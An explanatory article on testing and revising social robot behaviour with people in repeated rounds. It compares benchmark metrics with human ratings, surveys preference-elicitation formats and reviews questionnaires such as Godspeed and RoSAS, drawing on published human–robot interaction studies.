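# Testing and revising social robot behaviour with people in repeated rounds

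## What an evaluation cycle is and how it differs from a benchmark

A social robot is a robot whose job depends on how it behaves towards people. Examples include companion robots, robot receptionists and delivery robots that share a corridor with residents. The textbook *Human–Robot Interaction* (Bartneck, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a warehouse robot. When the robot picks up a box in an empty warehouse, it has only physics to deal with, but when it carries the box to a worker, it must also approach in a way the worker finds safe and appropriate. The book traces the first use of "social robot" in robotics to a 1978 magazine article about a household robot that would need social skills as well as balance and obstacle avoidance.

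An engineer can measure how far from a chair a social robot stops. Whether that distance is good depends on the person in the chair, so the engineer has to ask them. An evaluation cycle is a series of rounds in which designers show people a behaviour, collect their answers and use them to revise the behaviour. They then test the revised version in the next round.

The usual alternative to an evaluation cycle is a one-shot benchmark, in which a team tests a finished behaviour once in a fixed set of situations with a fixed scoring rule. A benchmark for approaching a seated person might use fifty simulated living rooms and award a point each time the robot stops between 0.5 and 1.2 metres from the chair without touching anything. A benchmark costs little and lets two laboratories compare their scores, but a high score isn't very useful if the scoring rule doesn't match what people want. Someone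 has to choose the distances before a benchmark begins, whereas a team running an evaluation cycle is trying to find out what they should be.

### Behaviours, preferences and raters

A behaviour is anything the robot does over a stretch of time that a person can perceive, such as a gesture, an approach or a spoken greeting. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) represents it as a sequence of states and actions, ξ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), where the states may be joint positions, video frames or sound frequencies. A preference is what a person would choose among the behaviours on offer. In the same notation, it is a function R that gives every behaviour a number, and the person prefers ξ₁ to ξ₂ when R(ξ₁) is greater than R(ξ₂). Designers cannot observe R directly, so they have to infer it from what people choose.

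Such a function ranks behaviours but does not set a level at which one becomes acceptable. Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026), in *CALM*, measured something close to acceptance. A humanoid 1.18 metres tall walked straight at each of 41 seated people, who pressed a button when it reached the edge of the distance they still found comfortable. From these distances, the researchers estimated how near the robot could come before more than one person in five would halt it. The estimates ranged from 0.88 to 1.47 metres, depending on how the robot held its arms. Someone who lets the robot come to 0.9 metres may still prefer 1.3 metres, but researchers would learn this only by asking the person to compare the two distances.

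Raters are the people who judge the robot. A panel is a group of raters whom the designers bring back in later rounds, and a fresh cohort is a group who have seen no earlier version. A query is the set of behaviours that a rater judges in one question.

### One round, worked through

In this example, a robot brings a television remote control to someone in an armchair. The numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

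The designers recruit twelve raters. The robot approaches each rater from the front three times, stopping once each at 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1 metres, in an order that varies between raters. Each rater then picks the distance they prefer and rates each one as too close, about right or too far. Two choose 0.5 metres, six choose 0.8 and four choose 1.1. Five call 0.8 metres too close and only one calls it too far, so the designers guess that the best single distance is a little further away and reset the robot to 0.95 metres, which completes the first round. In the second round, the same twelve people see 0.8, 0.95 and 1.1 metres, and seven choose 0.95. A third round could compare 0.9 and 1.0 metres, if raters can tell those distances apart.

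Dautenhahn, Walters and colleagues (2006), in *How May I Serve You?*, ran real trials with this scenario. At an evening event for convention delegates, the robot brought the remote control to 38 volunteers from the front, the left and the right, and stopped about half a metre away. Of those who answered, 76% called the distance about right and 5% called it too close. The researchers then repeated the trial in a laboratory with 15 new people, without revising the robot's behaviour first, so this was a repetition and not a second round. They now asked about the distance separately for each direction. Eight of the 15 said the robot stopped too close when it came from the front, and nobody said this about the left or the right. The first trial probably missed this because the researchers had asked only a general question about distance.

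The direction results point to a problem with the invented case above. Across both trials, 80% of people liked the frontal approach least, although the researchers had expected people to prefer it because it keeps the robot in full view. A team that adjusts only the distance of a frontal approach could spend a month of rounds refining the approach most people like least. Nielsen (2011), a specialist in software usability, describes the same hazard as hill-climbing, in which repeated revision improves the initial design but may never lead to a better one of a different kind.

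A team also cannot copy a distance from another study instead of asking its own participants. In *Social Roles and Baseline Proxemic Preferences for a Domestic Service Robot* (Koay, Syrdal and colleagues, 2014), a larger robot with an industrial arm served drinks and handed a hat to people on a sofa. The participants were comfortable at half a metre, the nearest distance tested, which is well inside the limits that Gao and colleagues estimated. The robots and tasks differed. A person has to be able to reach a drink, whereas the humanoid brought nothing. Exposure may also matter. Participants in *SensHRPS* (2025) talked with a robot for three minutes at each of four distances before they filled in a questionnaire, which is different from watching a robot approach and stop.

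### Improving one behaviour for many people, or adapting to one user

In the first round of the invented case, six raters wanted 0.8 metres and four wanted 1.1. If the designers have to ship a single setting, they will disappoint somebody. They succeed if more of the intended users, most of whom they will never meet, prefer the new version to the old one. A robot that adapts to its own user avoids this compromise because it can stop at 0.8 metres for one person and at 1.1 for another. It succeeds if its user ends up with a behaviour they like, whatever anybody else thinks of it, after no more questions than they are willing to answer.

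People often confuse designing one behaviour for many people with adapting a robot to one user, because both involve showing behaviours and collecting choices, but they require different evidence. When the aim is one behaviour for many people, twelve people who each answer once provide far more useful evidence than one person who answers twelve times. The reverse is true for a robot that adapts to one user. Designers who serve many people can check the result with a fresh cohort at the end. With a single user, the best available check is to ask that person again later, preferably without saying which version is which.

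The experience of answering queries also matters more when the same person has to keep answering them. Dennler and colleagues had users teach a small robot called Blossom to make expressive gestures, and a robot arm to hand over objects, by ranking sets of behaviours. They point out that the queries that teach the robot most can be discouraging to answer. As the robot's estimate improves, the most informative behaviours to compare are ones it predicts the user will value about equally, and these need not be good ones. The user can therefore see no progress even though the robot is learning. A rater who answers one query and goes home has little reason to mind this, but an owner who has to keep teaching the robot may give up.

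Koay and colleagues looked for what they call a baseline, meaning default settings that users find acceptable and prefer. Designers can establish a default with many people and then let the robot adjust to its owner.

### Improving a behaviour and judging it

Designers can test a behaviour to improve it or to judge it. When they want to improve it, they use the results to decide what to try next. This kind of test can be small and informal, and they can change it halfway through. Judging the finished behaviour means finding out, for themselves or for a sceptical buyer, whether it is better than some alternative, so designers have to choose the alternative, the raters and the scoring beforehand.

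The same answers should not be used both to choose a setting and to show that people prefer it. Suppose the twelve raters in the second round had no preference and picked at random. Each of the three distances would get four votes on average, but the designers look at whichever distance comes out ahead, and the leader would average about 5.7 votes by luck alone. About one time in five, one of the distances would get seven or more. If the designers then showed the same three distances to twelve new people who were equally indifferent, the earlier winner would average only four votes. The seven votes for 0.95 metres were therefore a good reason to keep that setting for the next round, but they are weak evidence that people prefer it.

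A statistician can correct for choosing the best of three versions, but correcting for a whole cycle is much harder because the designers have also dropped some versions, reworded a question and followed up one rater's chance remark. Each of those decisions fits the behaviour a little more closely to the people who answered. Using new raters avoids this problem, but the designers have to recruit them.

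In *Look Further*, Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot study to decide how a delivery robot should pass people in the hallways of apartment buildings. Ten people in a straight corridor met a robot that stopped for them, one that kept to the side throughout, and one that started in the middle and then moved aside. They liked the one that moved aside best. When it moved aside 6 metres away, it felt uncomfortably close, and at 10 metres it confused some of them, so the team chose 8 metres and built a navigation system that used that distance.

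They then ran a separate study in which 42 participants rated the resulting behaviour against three conventional ones, two of which reacted only within 1.2 metres of a person. When robot and person met head-on, the new behaviour scored significantly higher on safety, smoothness and politeness. At blind corners, no behaviour scored better than the others, and participants wanted different things. The team could not have learned this from the pilot, in which ten people approved of the behaviour in a corridor, because it had not included corners. When raters disagree like this, adapting to each resident may work better than using a single behaviour for everybody.

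### Where the method comes from

Software designers were working in rounds long before most roboticists. Nielsen (1993), in *Iterative user-interface design*, described four projects in which designers tested each version of an interface and revised it. The median gain in overall usability was 38% per revision and 165% from the first version to the last, roughly what three successive 38% gains would give. Bailey (2005), in *The Value of Iterative Design*, recounts an early controlled experiment that found smaller gains. Programmers each built a system and improved it over three or four rounds of usability testing, after which users completed 16% more tasks and worked 26% faster. The two sets of figures don't contradict each other, because they use different measures, but the difference is a reason to be cautious about applying the larger percentages to robots.

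*Using the RITE method to improve products* (Medlock, Wixon and colleagues, 2002) named a faster variant, Rapid Iterative Testing and Evaluation, in which a team may change the product after watching a single person. The paper's example is the tutorial of the computer game Age of Empires II. The first player was told to chop wood and got lost because there were no trees on the screen. The team put trees in view, and none of the next 15 players had the problem. The team revised the tutorial six times over the first ten players and fixed 30 of the 31 problems they found. Some fixes failed at first. When players misunderstood how to produce soldiers, the team standardised the wording on "train", but the next player made the same mistake, so the team switched to "create".

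Six more players then used the final version without further changes, and none of the repaired problems came back. If a problem affects a share p of players, the chance that at least one of six will run into it is 1 − (1 − p)⁶, which is 88% for a problem that affects three players in ten and 47% for one that affects one in ten. The check was therefore good at catching common problems and poor at catching rare ones. Medlock and colleagues list skipping it among the dangers of the method, since a team that does so can't be sure its last version is better than the earlier ones. Robot designers can make revisions at the same pace, but they would need to adapt the final check. A player either finds the trees or doesn't, but a stopping distance that nobody complains about may still be one that few people would choose.

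*Adapting Robot Behavior for Human-Robot Interaction* (Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues, 2008) describes a robot that adapted to people without asking them questions. It detected small body signals from the person in front of it and used them to adjust its distance, how much it met the person's gaze, and the speed and timing of its movements. It learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The researchers tried it with twelve people and reported that it could adapt to individual preferences. With this method, users don't have to answer questions, but the designers have to assume that they know which movements mean discomfort.

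The third source is machine learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated agent and asked which was better. They trained a network, called a preference model, to predict the answers, and the agent trained on those predictions while people kept comparing new clips. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Results were worse when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start. In the video game Pong, for example, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. The early answers were about early behaviour, so they were a poor guide once the agent began to play differently.

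### The order of the work

A team that wants to improve a social robot with people's help first decides whether a benchmark score would be enough to answer its question. If not, the team chooses whom to ask and in what form. It uses the answers to estimate what people want and pick the behaviours to show next, then revises the robot and repeats the process. During these rounds, the team has to watch for changes in the answers caused by the repeated asking rather than by the robot. It also has to notice when further rounds stop making a difference. It then tests the last version against an earlier one with people who have seen neither. The budget limits all of this from the start, so the team also has to work out what each round costs and whether a model critic, a language or vision-language model that judges the robot in place of a person, can do some of the rating.

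## Deciding whether a benchmark score is enough

A team that can answer its question with a benchmark doesn't have to recruit participants. Whether a benchmark is enough depends mainly on how closely its score follows people's opinions of the robot. Researchers have recently compared the two for navigation, gestures and behaviour in the home.

### What benchmarks measure and why researchers want them

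Most benchmarks for social robots test navigation. A robot, usually a simulated one, drives to a goal past some pedestrians, and software computes scores from the paths. Some scores describe the trip, such as whether the robot arrived, how long it took and how often it hit something. Others are proxies for people's reactions, such as the smallest distance between the robot and a person, or the share of the trip spent in somebody's personal space. Gesture benchmarks compare a generated movement with recordings of human speakers. A benchmark can also count how often a robot's action matches a recorded human choice.

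*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) argues that benchmarks can speed up progress in social navigation, as they did in computer vision and language processing, by letting researchers compare methods and see where each one fails. In the iGibson Challenge of 2021, for example, more than a dozen teams entered methods for steering a robot through 15 simulated household scenes with moving pedestrians. The organisers could rank the entries because they scored them all on how quickly the robot reached its goal and how well it kept its distance from people. They could not have done this if each team had run its own survey with its own questions. Surveys are also expensive, and a small one may give a different result when another laboratory repeats it.

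Some tests should not involve people. Engineers find out what one part of a navigation system contributes by switching that part off and seeing what gets worse. If the part helps prevent collisions, this test is much safer in simulation.

Francis and colleagues still treat ratings from people who have experienced the robot as the gold standard. They recommend using computed metrics in simulation to filter out bad versions, then validated questionnaires once the robot is reliable. Of the nine benchmarks they reviewed, only one based its evaluation fully on human data, and laboratories had to set that one up by hand.

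Whether a robot passes also depends on choices made in the scoring rules. Francis and colleagues illustrate personal space with a radius of 1.2 metres, but a common metric called personal space compliance uses 0.5 metres. A robot that stops 0.8 metres from someone would pass with the 0.5-metre radius but fail with the 1.2-metre one. More than one in five of the people Gao and colleagues tested would have stopped the humanoid robot before it got that close.

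### Comparing computed scores with human ratings

*Metrics vs Surveys* (Trepella, Martini and colleagues, 2025) compared metrics with ratings for a real wheeled robot in eight laboratory scenarios. These included passing someone in a corridor, crossing the paths of several walkers, and dealing with a curious person who followed the robot and got in its way. The robot went through each scenario three times with different controller settings, for 24 runs in total.

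The researchers computed 11 metrics from the recorded paths. Four described the robot's trip: time to goal, path length, total change of heading and average speed. Another was the robot's average distance to the closest person, and four more gave the share of time it spent in each of four zones around people, from intimate to public. The last two were versions of "social work", which treats people, robots and obstacles as if they pushed one another away and adds up the pushes.

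Seventy people from Italy, Spain and France then watched top-down animations of the runs. They rated how unobtrusive, friendly and smooth the robot was, and how well it acted in advance to avoid collisions. In every scenario, the ratings differed significantly between the three runs, so the raters could tell the settings apart.

The researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort the 24 runs into two groups, once by the 11 metrics and once by the human ratings. If the metrics captured what people cared about, the two sortings should be similar. The researchers measured this with the adjusted Rand index, which counts the pairs of runs that are in the same group in both sortings or in different groups in both, and corrects for the number expected by chance. Identical sortings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

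The result was −0.04, so the two sortings were unrelated. If the groups were roughly equal in size, only about half the runs fell into matching groups, as would happen by tossing a coin for each run.

This may be partly because the researchers rescaled each metric within its scenario, so that the best of the three runs always scored 1, but did not rescale the ratings. If people disliked all three runs in a difficult scenario, their ratings would be low, but the best run on each metric would still score 1.

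The researchers then tried all 2,047 possible combinations of the eleven metrics. The best one reached an index of 0.54. It combined average speed, social work per second, time in intimate space, time in personal space and average distance to the closest person. With groups of about equal size, 0.54 means about 21 of the 24 runs matched.

This figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the subset and scored it on the same 24 runs. The votes for 0.95 metres in the remote control example had the same weakness. As a rough guide to how much luck could contribute, someone who sorts 24 runs by tossing coins has about one chance in 3,600 of matching at least 21 of them. With 2,047 independent attempts, the chance that at least one does this well rises to about 43%. The subsets overlap, so they amount to far fewer independent attempts and the true chance is lower. Finding out how much of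 the 0.54 is real would require testing the same five metrics on new runs.

Several metrics correlated with ratings when the researchers tested them one at a time: average distance to the closest person, time in intimate space, time in social space, time to goal and average speed. Total change of heading ought to reflect smoothness, but only time to goal correlated with smoothness strongly enough to meet the researchers' threshold. Trepella and colleagues propose using metrics for preliminary screening and surveys for final validation, which seems right on this evidence. Their raters only saw the robot move around a plan of the room, and might have judged it differently if they had been standing in its way.

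Milkin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation*, compared 13 metrics with ratings from 101 people who watched virtual characters gesture as they spoke. No single metric tracked all five qualities that people rated. One metric, beat consistency, measures how closely gestures coincide with the rhythm of speech. Averaged over a large test set, it ranked the four animation systems roughly as viewers did. But across the 60 clips that people rated, those with better beat consistency tended to get lower ratings on all five qualities. A designer might therefore choose the right system with this metric but go wrong using it to decide which gestures to keep.

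Combining metrics helped a little. For each quality, Milkin and colleagues fitted a formula that predicted the ratings from all 13 metrics, then tested it on clips left out of the fitting. The correlations between predictions and ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.78, where 1 means a perfect match in ranking, and were at most 0.08 higher than those of the best single metric. Testing on left-out clips avoids the main problem with the best subset in *Metrics vs Surveys*, but each left-out clip came from a system that had also supplied clips for the fitting, so the formulas might do worse on a new system.

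### Why a rude robot can score well

If a robot drives straight at someone, that person will usually step aside, and the recording will show a smooth trip with no collision. Wenzel and Probst (2025), in *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot*, demonstrated this problem with a simulation in which a robot and a simulated person started 20 metres apart and swapped places. Each either gave way early or carried on as if the other were not there, which made four encounters. The researchers then computed ten common metrics, four of which appear below with a new one they proposed. Jerk measures how abruptly the robot's acceleration changes, and time to collision is how long it would take the two to collide if both kept moving as they were.

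| Who gives way | Robot's average speed (m/s) | Robot's maximum jerk (m/s³) | Average clearance (m) | Minimum time to collision (s) | Responsibility (robot, person) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0, 0 |
| Only the person | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.18 | 3.63 | 0, 1 |
| Only the robot | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.18 | 3.63 | 1, 0 |
| Both | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.54 | 4.79 | 0.5, 0.5 |

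The robot that ignores the person is slightly faster and smoother than the one that steps aside. Clearance and time to collision are the same for both robots, because these metrics depend only on how close the robot and the person come, regardless of who moves. Both metrics improve when the robot and the person both give way, but even when only one does, the values are too high to indicate a problem.

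The new metric, responsibility, measures who resolved the conflict. At each moment, the software assumes that both will continue in a straight line and works out how far apart they will be at their closest. It then computes a conflict potential:

CP = max(0, 1 − d / (r₁ + r₂))

Here d is the predicted closest distance between the two bodies, and r₁ and r₂ are their radii. The potential is 1 if they are heading for a direct collision and 0 if they will miss each other. Each time one body changes course or speed, the software credits it with the resulting drop in potential. Each body's responsibility is its total credit divided by the potential at the start.

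The metric separates the four encounters as intended, but Wenzel and Probst did not ask anyone to rate the encounters, so it is still unclear how well responsibility predicts people's opinions. The underlying problem also occurs outside simulations. Francis and colleagues report that robots with a good safety record among their developers later collided with visitors. This was probably because the developers had learned to keep clear of the robots without realising it.

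A good score for one component also doesn't guarantee that the whole robot will work well. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, had 80 people work in pairs to build towers of blocks while a robot drove among them in a space 3.5 metres square. Each pair completed five trials, with the robot handling people's movements differently in each. Researchers usually judge methods for predicting movement by their average displacement error, which is the mean distance between a person's predicted and actual positions. In this study, lower error did not go with less discomfort or a lower reported workload, and people and robot together got less done when the error was lower. One reason may be that two predictions with the same average error can be wrong in different ways. For example, if the robot underestimates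 someone's speed, it may try to pass in front of them and end up blocking their way.

People and the robot got more done when the robot ignored people than when it used either of the two most sophisticated methods. But people felt more uncomfortable when it ignored them than when it used one of those two methods, so a benchmark that measured only productivity would have led to the wrong choice.

### Learning a metric from human ratings

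Researchers can also train a model on human ratings and use its predictions as the score. Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) did this for whole trips in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*. They collected 4,427 robot trajectories, 182 from real robots and the rest from simulators. Raters watched each one from above, read a short description of the robot's task and moved a slider between "extremely bad" and "extremely good". The researchers trained a neural network, SN26, to predict these ratings.

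SN26's predictions had a correlation of 0.797 with the human scores on trajectories held out of training. None of the 16 hand-made metrics the researchers tried had a correlation stronger than about 0.42, positive or negative. The smallest distance to a person had almost no linear correlation with the scores (0.009), but its rank correlation was 0.397. This could happen if extra distance matters a lot when the robot is close and hardly at all when it is far away.

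SN26 also takes the task into account. When the robot was looking for a fire extinguisher, the slowest trips scored close to zero. When it was carrying samples of a deadly virus, the model penalised high speed and required more distance from people for a good score. A benchmark with one fixed threshold for speed or distance cannot adjust for the task.

The selection of raters limits SN26 to predicting the opinions of people who mostly agreed with each other. The researchers began with 49 raters and kept 22, dropping those who had not answered every control question, who were inconsistent when a question came up twice, or whose answers were too far from the group average. It makes sense to exclude careless people, but the last test could also exclude someone who honestly disagrees, such as a person who always wants the robot to stay further away than others do.

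The training data also covers only robots driving to a goal in rooms between 6 and 10 metres across. A team with a similar robot could use SN26 to discard poor versions with little effort, but should be more careful about revising the robot to raise its score, because the new behaviour may be unlike anything the raters saw. The agent that learned Pong from early comparisons alone failed in much the same way.

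### Scoring a robot against stored choices

Some decisions have no obvious numerical measure, such as whether a companion robot should offer comfort or stay quietly nearby when someone is upset but busy working. For *InterSocialBench*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 210 household scenarios like this, each with a list of feasible actions drawn from a set of 18. They gave 40 scenarios to each of 100 people, who chose the action they would prefer in each scenario and separately marked which actions were appropriate or inappropriate.

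Asking people separately which actions were appropriate and which they preferred was useful. In one scenario, the robot is low on battery and has to start a task in about 25 minutes. Fourteen of 17 people thought it appropriate for the robot to go and charge, and 12 thought it appropriate to keep the person quiet company. Of the 16 who gave a valid first choice, 11 preferred charging and only one preferred quiet company. A benchmark that recorded only which actions people found appropriate would rate these two as nearly equal.

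People often disagreed about the best action. In an average scenario, 51.5% of respondents made the most popular action their first choice. A robot that always took the most popular action would match only 49.1% of all first choices, so a score should be read against that figure. The best simple method that Xu and colleagues tried was to have a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answer under 16 different personalities and take a vote. It matched 41.0% of first choices, not far below the most that a robot could achieve by giving everyone the same answer. A robot with information about its own user might do better, so Xu and colleagues do not treat the level of agreement as a ceiling.

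Matches alone can also be misleading. A method that ignored the situation and ranked actions by their general popularity matched 15.4% of first choices, compared with 10.3% for random picking. But 44.7% of the time it chose an action that the person had marked as inappropriate, compared with 37.3% for random picking.

Each questionnaire also repeated one scenario. Forty-three people made the same first choice both times and 56 did not, with one record missing. Xu and colleagues caution against concluding that most people lack stable preferences, because one repeated scenario per person is not enough to establish that. It also cannot separate inattention from a real change of mind or an effect of context. The researchers use the result to check data quality, not to set a limit on how well a method could predict people's choices. The answers were far from random, since random clicking would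 have produced a match only about one time in ten. Someone who likes two actions about equally could pick a different one the second time. Still, a robot that has to learn what one user wants should not rely on a single answer.

Benchmark designers often reduce this kind of disagreement to an average. *StARS* (2026), a paper on recommending socially appropriate robot actions, points out that models trained on averaged ratings may hide real differences between people. Replacing people with language models could have a similar effect. Xu and colleagues had seven models answer under the same 16 personalities. After adjusting for the number of answers, they found that people gave an average of 4.68 different first choices per scenario, while the models gave between 2.06 and 3.46. A team that used these models as critics would underestimate how much its users disagree.

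### Choosing between a benchmark, one survey and several rounds

A benchmark is enough when the team can say in advance what counts as success and nobody's opinion would change the answer. It can show whether a robot reaches the armchair, whether it hits anything on the way, and whether it stops at the designers' chosen distance of 0.95 metres. It can also show whether a software update has broken something. The team can therefore also use benchmarks within an evaluation cycle, to test each revision before it takes up participants' time.

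Before using a benchmark score in place of people's opinions, the team needs evidence that the two agree for its kind of robot and setting. This evidence should come from runs not used to choose or train the metric. A metric that passes this check can help the team discard clearly bad versions, but it is less reliable for choosing between two good ones, since small differences in score may not correspond to anything people notice.

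Asking people once is enough when the options already exist and the team only has to choose between them. A hospital buying one of two delivery robots doesn't need a second round if enough staff try both. One round is also enough to compare a finished behaviour with a conventional one, as Shiba and colleagues did, or to check whether a metric matches people's judgements.

Several rounds are worth running when the answers will change what the team builds. The best behaviour may not be among the first options. If most raters prefer the largest of three stopping distances, for example, an even larger one may be better, but the team has to test it with them to find out. Revisions can also cause new problems that nobody could have mentioned in the first round. A robot that adapts to one user needs repeated answers because it learns only a little about what that person wants from each one.

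If people want different things, further rounds will not help, and the team would probably do more good by letting users change the setting.

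## Choosing whom to ask and how to ask them

In the remote control example, raters chose a distance and also rated each one. The designers learned from the choices which distance was most popular, and from the ratings which way to adjust it.

### Six ways to find out what someone prefers

| Format | What the rater does | What the team records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating | Gives a behaviour a score, such as 1 to 5 | A number for each behaviour |
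| Choice between two | Watches two behaviours and picks one | Which one won |
| Ranking | Puts three or more behaviours in order | An order, without the size of the gaps |
| Free text | Says or writes what was good or bad | Comments that someone has to interpret |
| Correction or demonstration | Moves the robot, or shows it what to do | A new position or movement |
| Behavioural signals | Reacts to the robot or uses it as usual | Gaze, time spent, whether the person leaves |

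Ratings are quick to collect because a rater needs to see only one behaviour at a time. They can also show that people dislike every version, which asking people to choose between two versions cannot. Their main weakness is that people use scales differently. One person may give a 4 to anything that works, while another saves it for something impressive. If one group rates the old version and another rates the new one, a difference between the groups can look like a difference between the versions. Having everyone rate both versions helps, because the team can then compare each person's own scores.

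Asking people to choose between two behaviours avoids rating scales and suits small differences that are hard to score. But the team doesn't learn how strong a preference is, or whether there is one. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (De Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025), 31 people compared pairs of paths that a simulated robot took near a standing person. They had to pick one path before moving on, so the data don't distinguish a guess from a firm preference.

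Ranking three behaviours gives three pairwise comparisons in one answer. This works well when the behaviours are short enough to remember, but with longer lists the middle places can become arbitrary. De Heuvel and colleagues also had people rank three ways of viewing the robot. About 81% put virtual reality first for usefulness, while the three came out roughly even for ease of use. Because ties were not allowed, a team with only one person's ranking could not have told whether that person cared about the order.

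Free text is most useful in early rounds, when the designers don't yet know what to ask about. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) asked people to explain how cute they found a robot, and some gave one reason for its face and another for its body. A score from 1 to 5 would have hidden this. The researchers also converted comments into scores of −1, 0 or 1, which are easy to average but lose the detail. People may also misjudge why they disliked something, so a comment is better treated as an idea for the next version than as an explanation of what went wrong.

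Raters can use a correction to give an answer that the designers did not offer, for example by pushing the robot back to 0.93 metres when that distance was not an option. Corrections suit settings that people can easily adjust, such as distance, speed or volume. They work less well for a gesture that involves seven joints, because few people could demonstrate a good one. The instructions also affect how a correction should be interpreted, because people asked to mark the limit of their comfort, as in *CALM*, may not be marking the distance they prefer.

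Behavioural signals require no effort from the rater, but they are ambiguous. A long look at a robot can mean interest or alarm, and a person who walks away may be bored or late for a meeting.

### How much one answer can carry

Information theory gives a way to compare these formats. One bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. An answer with n options carries at most log₂ n bits on average, and it reaches that maximum when all the options are equally likely. A choice between two therefore carries at most 1 bit, and a five-point rating at most 2.3. Three behaviours can be ranked in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, so a ranking carries at most 2.6 bits.

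Ratings look even better after allowing for time, since a rater watches only one behaviour to give a rating but two to make a choice and three to make a ranking. But people rarely use all five points equally. If a rater gives a 4 six times in ten, a 5 three times and a 3 once, the most information a rating can carry falls from 2.3 bits to 1.3, and some of that reflects the rater's habits rather than the robot.

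Noise lowers the figure for every format. Suppose a rater sometimes picks the behaviour they like less, with probability e. A choice between two then carries at most

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits. If the rater is right nine times in ten, that is 0.53 bits. At eight times in ten it is only 0.28, so the team would need at least four such answers to collect one bit. Rankings have the same problem, because people easily swap two behaviours that they like about equally. The next section deals with how a preference model makes use of such answers.

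These ceilings don't measure how useful an answer is. A comment such as "it came up behind me" could save a team several rounds of adjusting the wrong setting.

### Asking people or watching what they do

Explicit feedback is an answer that someone gives on purpose, while implicit feedback is what a team infers from the person's behaviour. Mitsunaga and colleagues, for example, built a robot that inferred feedback from people's body signals.

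Maroto-Gómez, Malfaz and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Activity Selection in Assistive Social Robots*, compared the two. A robot called Mini showed photos and videos and played music to 24 people, each of whom used it for at least five sessions of about 20 minutes. It asked eight of them to score every activity from 0 to 5. It never asked another eight, and instead computed a score from what they did:

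score = 2 × chosen + 2 × finished + typical length

Each term is 1 or 0. The first term records whether the person, not the robot, picked the activity. The second records whether they let it finish, and the third whether it lasted about as long as it did for other people. For the remaining eight participants, the robot computed this score every time, asked for a rating about half the time, and averaged the two when it had both.

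Everyone had rated the activities in an online survey beforehand, so the researchers could check what the robot had learned. The correlation between the learned preferences and the survey ratings was 0.57 when the robot used asking alone, 0.81 when it used both kinds of feedback, and 0.18 (not statistically significant) when it used behaviour alone.

The formula may be one reason behaviour alone did badly. A video the robot picked could score at most 3 even if the person loved it, while a video the person picked would score at least 2 even if they disliked it and stopped it.

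Combining both kinds of feedback may have worked better partly because people in that group used the robot more. Mini started with a score of 5 for every activity, so it needed several plays to learn that someone disliked one. All eight people in the behaviour-only group had given an activity called "noise" a 1 in the survey. Three of them heard it six or seven times, and their learned scores fell below 2. The other five heard it only twice, and their scores were still between 3.7 and 4.6. Everyone in the combined group heard it at least four times. That group also did more activities, averaging 143 per person, compared with 104 in the behaviour-only group and 89 in the group that the robot always asked. A fairer comparison would give each group the same number of plays.

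In *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, Candon (2026) found that nonverbal reactions such as facial expressions can help a model predict people's preferences, which supports using them alongside explicit feedback. Candon also found that the wording and timing of a robot's reminders changed how people gave explicit feedback, so a team should keep the reminders the same across rounds.

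### Godspeed and RoSAS

Many researchers use a standard questionnaire, partly to compare their results with those of other laboratories. One of the most popular is Godspeed, from 2009. It has 24 pairs of words, such as "unfriendly" and "friendly", and the rater chooses a position between the two words on a five-point scale. The pairs form five groups: anthropomorphism (how humanlike the robot seems), animacy (how alive it seems), likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. As *Artificial Empathy Classification* (2023) points out, raters describe their own emotional state in the safety items.

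Godspeed is popular despite some doubts about what it measures. The HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024), an expert review, records that the original paper reported reliability, meaning that the items within a group give consistent answers. The review found no test of validity, meaning whether the items measure what they are supposed to, and no test of whether they form five groups. *Warmth and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior* (Scheunemann, Cuijpers and Salge, 2020) describes a later analysis of answers from 215 people, in which the items for likeability and perceived intelligence mostly grouped together, but those for anthropomorphism and animacy overlapped. Researchers also often leave out parts of the questionnaire, according to *How Can I Assist You Today?* (2024), so two studies that used Godspeed may not have asked the same questions.

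The Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS) has 18 items, six each for warmth, competence and discomfort. The HRI Scale Database's *Robotic Social Attribute Scale (RoSAS)* (2024) defines warmth as whether the robot seems to intend help or harm, and competence as whether it seems able to carry out that intention. The scale's developers did not explicitly define discomfort.

The original validation of RoSAS used pictures of robots, which left open whether the scale would work for a robot that moves. In *Validation of the Robot Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS) for Human-Robot Interaction*, Pan, Croft and Niemeyer (2017) had people hand objects to a robot and found that each group of items still measured a single thing consistently. For an evaluation cycle, it matters more whether people choose the robots that score well.

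Scheunemann and colleagues tested this with 36 people and a small ball-shaped robot that rolled around a table. Each person interacted with three versions of its behaviour, which the researchers had deliberately made similar, and filled in both questionnaires after each one. At the end, participants said which version they would choose to interact with again. Eleven chose version A, seven chose B, thirteen chose C and five had no preference. For each group of items, the researchers checked whether the version a person scored highest was the one they chose.

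Only warmth and competence had a statistically significant association with the choice. Knowing which version a person rated warmest reduced the uncertainty about their choice by 18%, and knowing which they rated most competent reduced it by 14%. For likeability the reduction was 6%, which is about what unrelated answers would produce by chance in a sample of this size. People rated A significantly more likeable than the other two versions, but more of them chose C.

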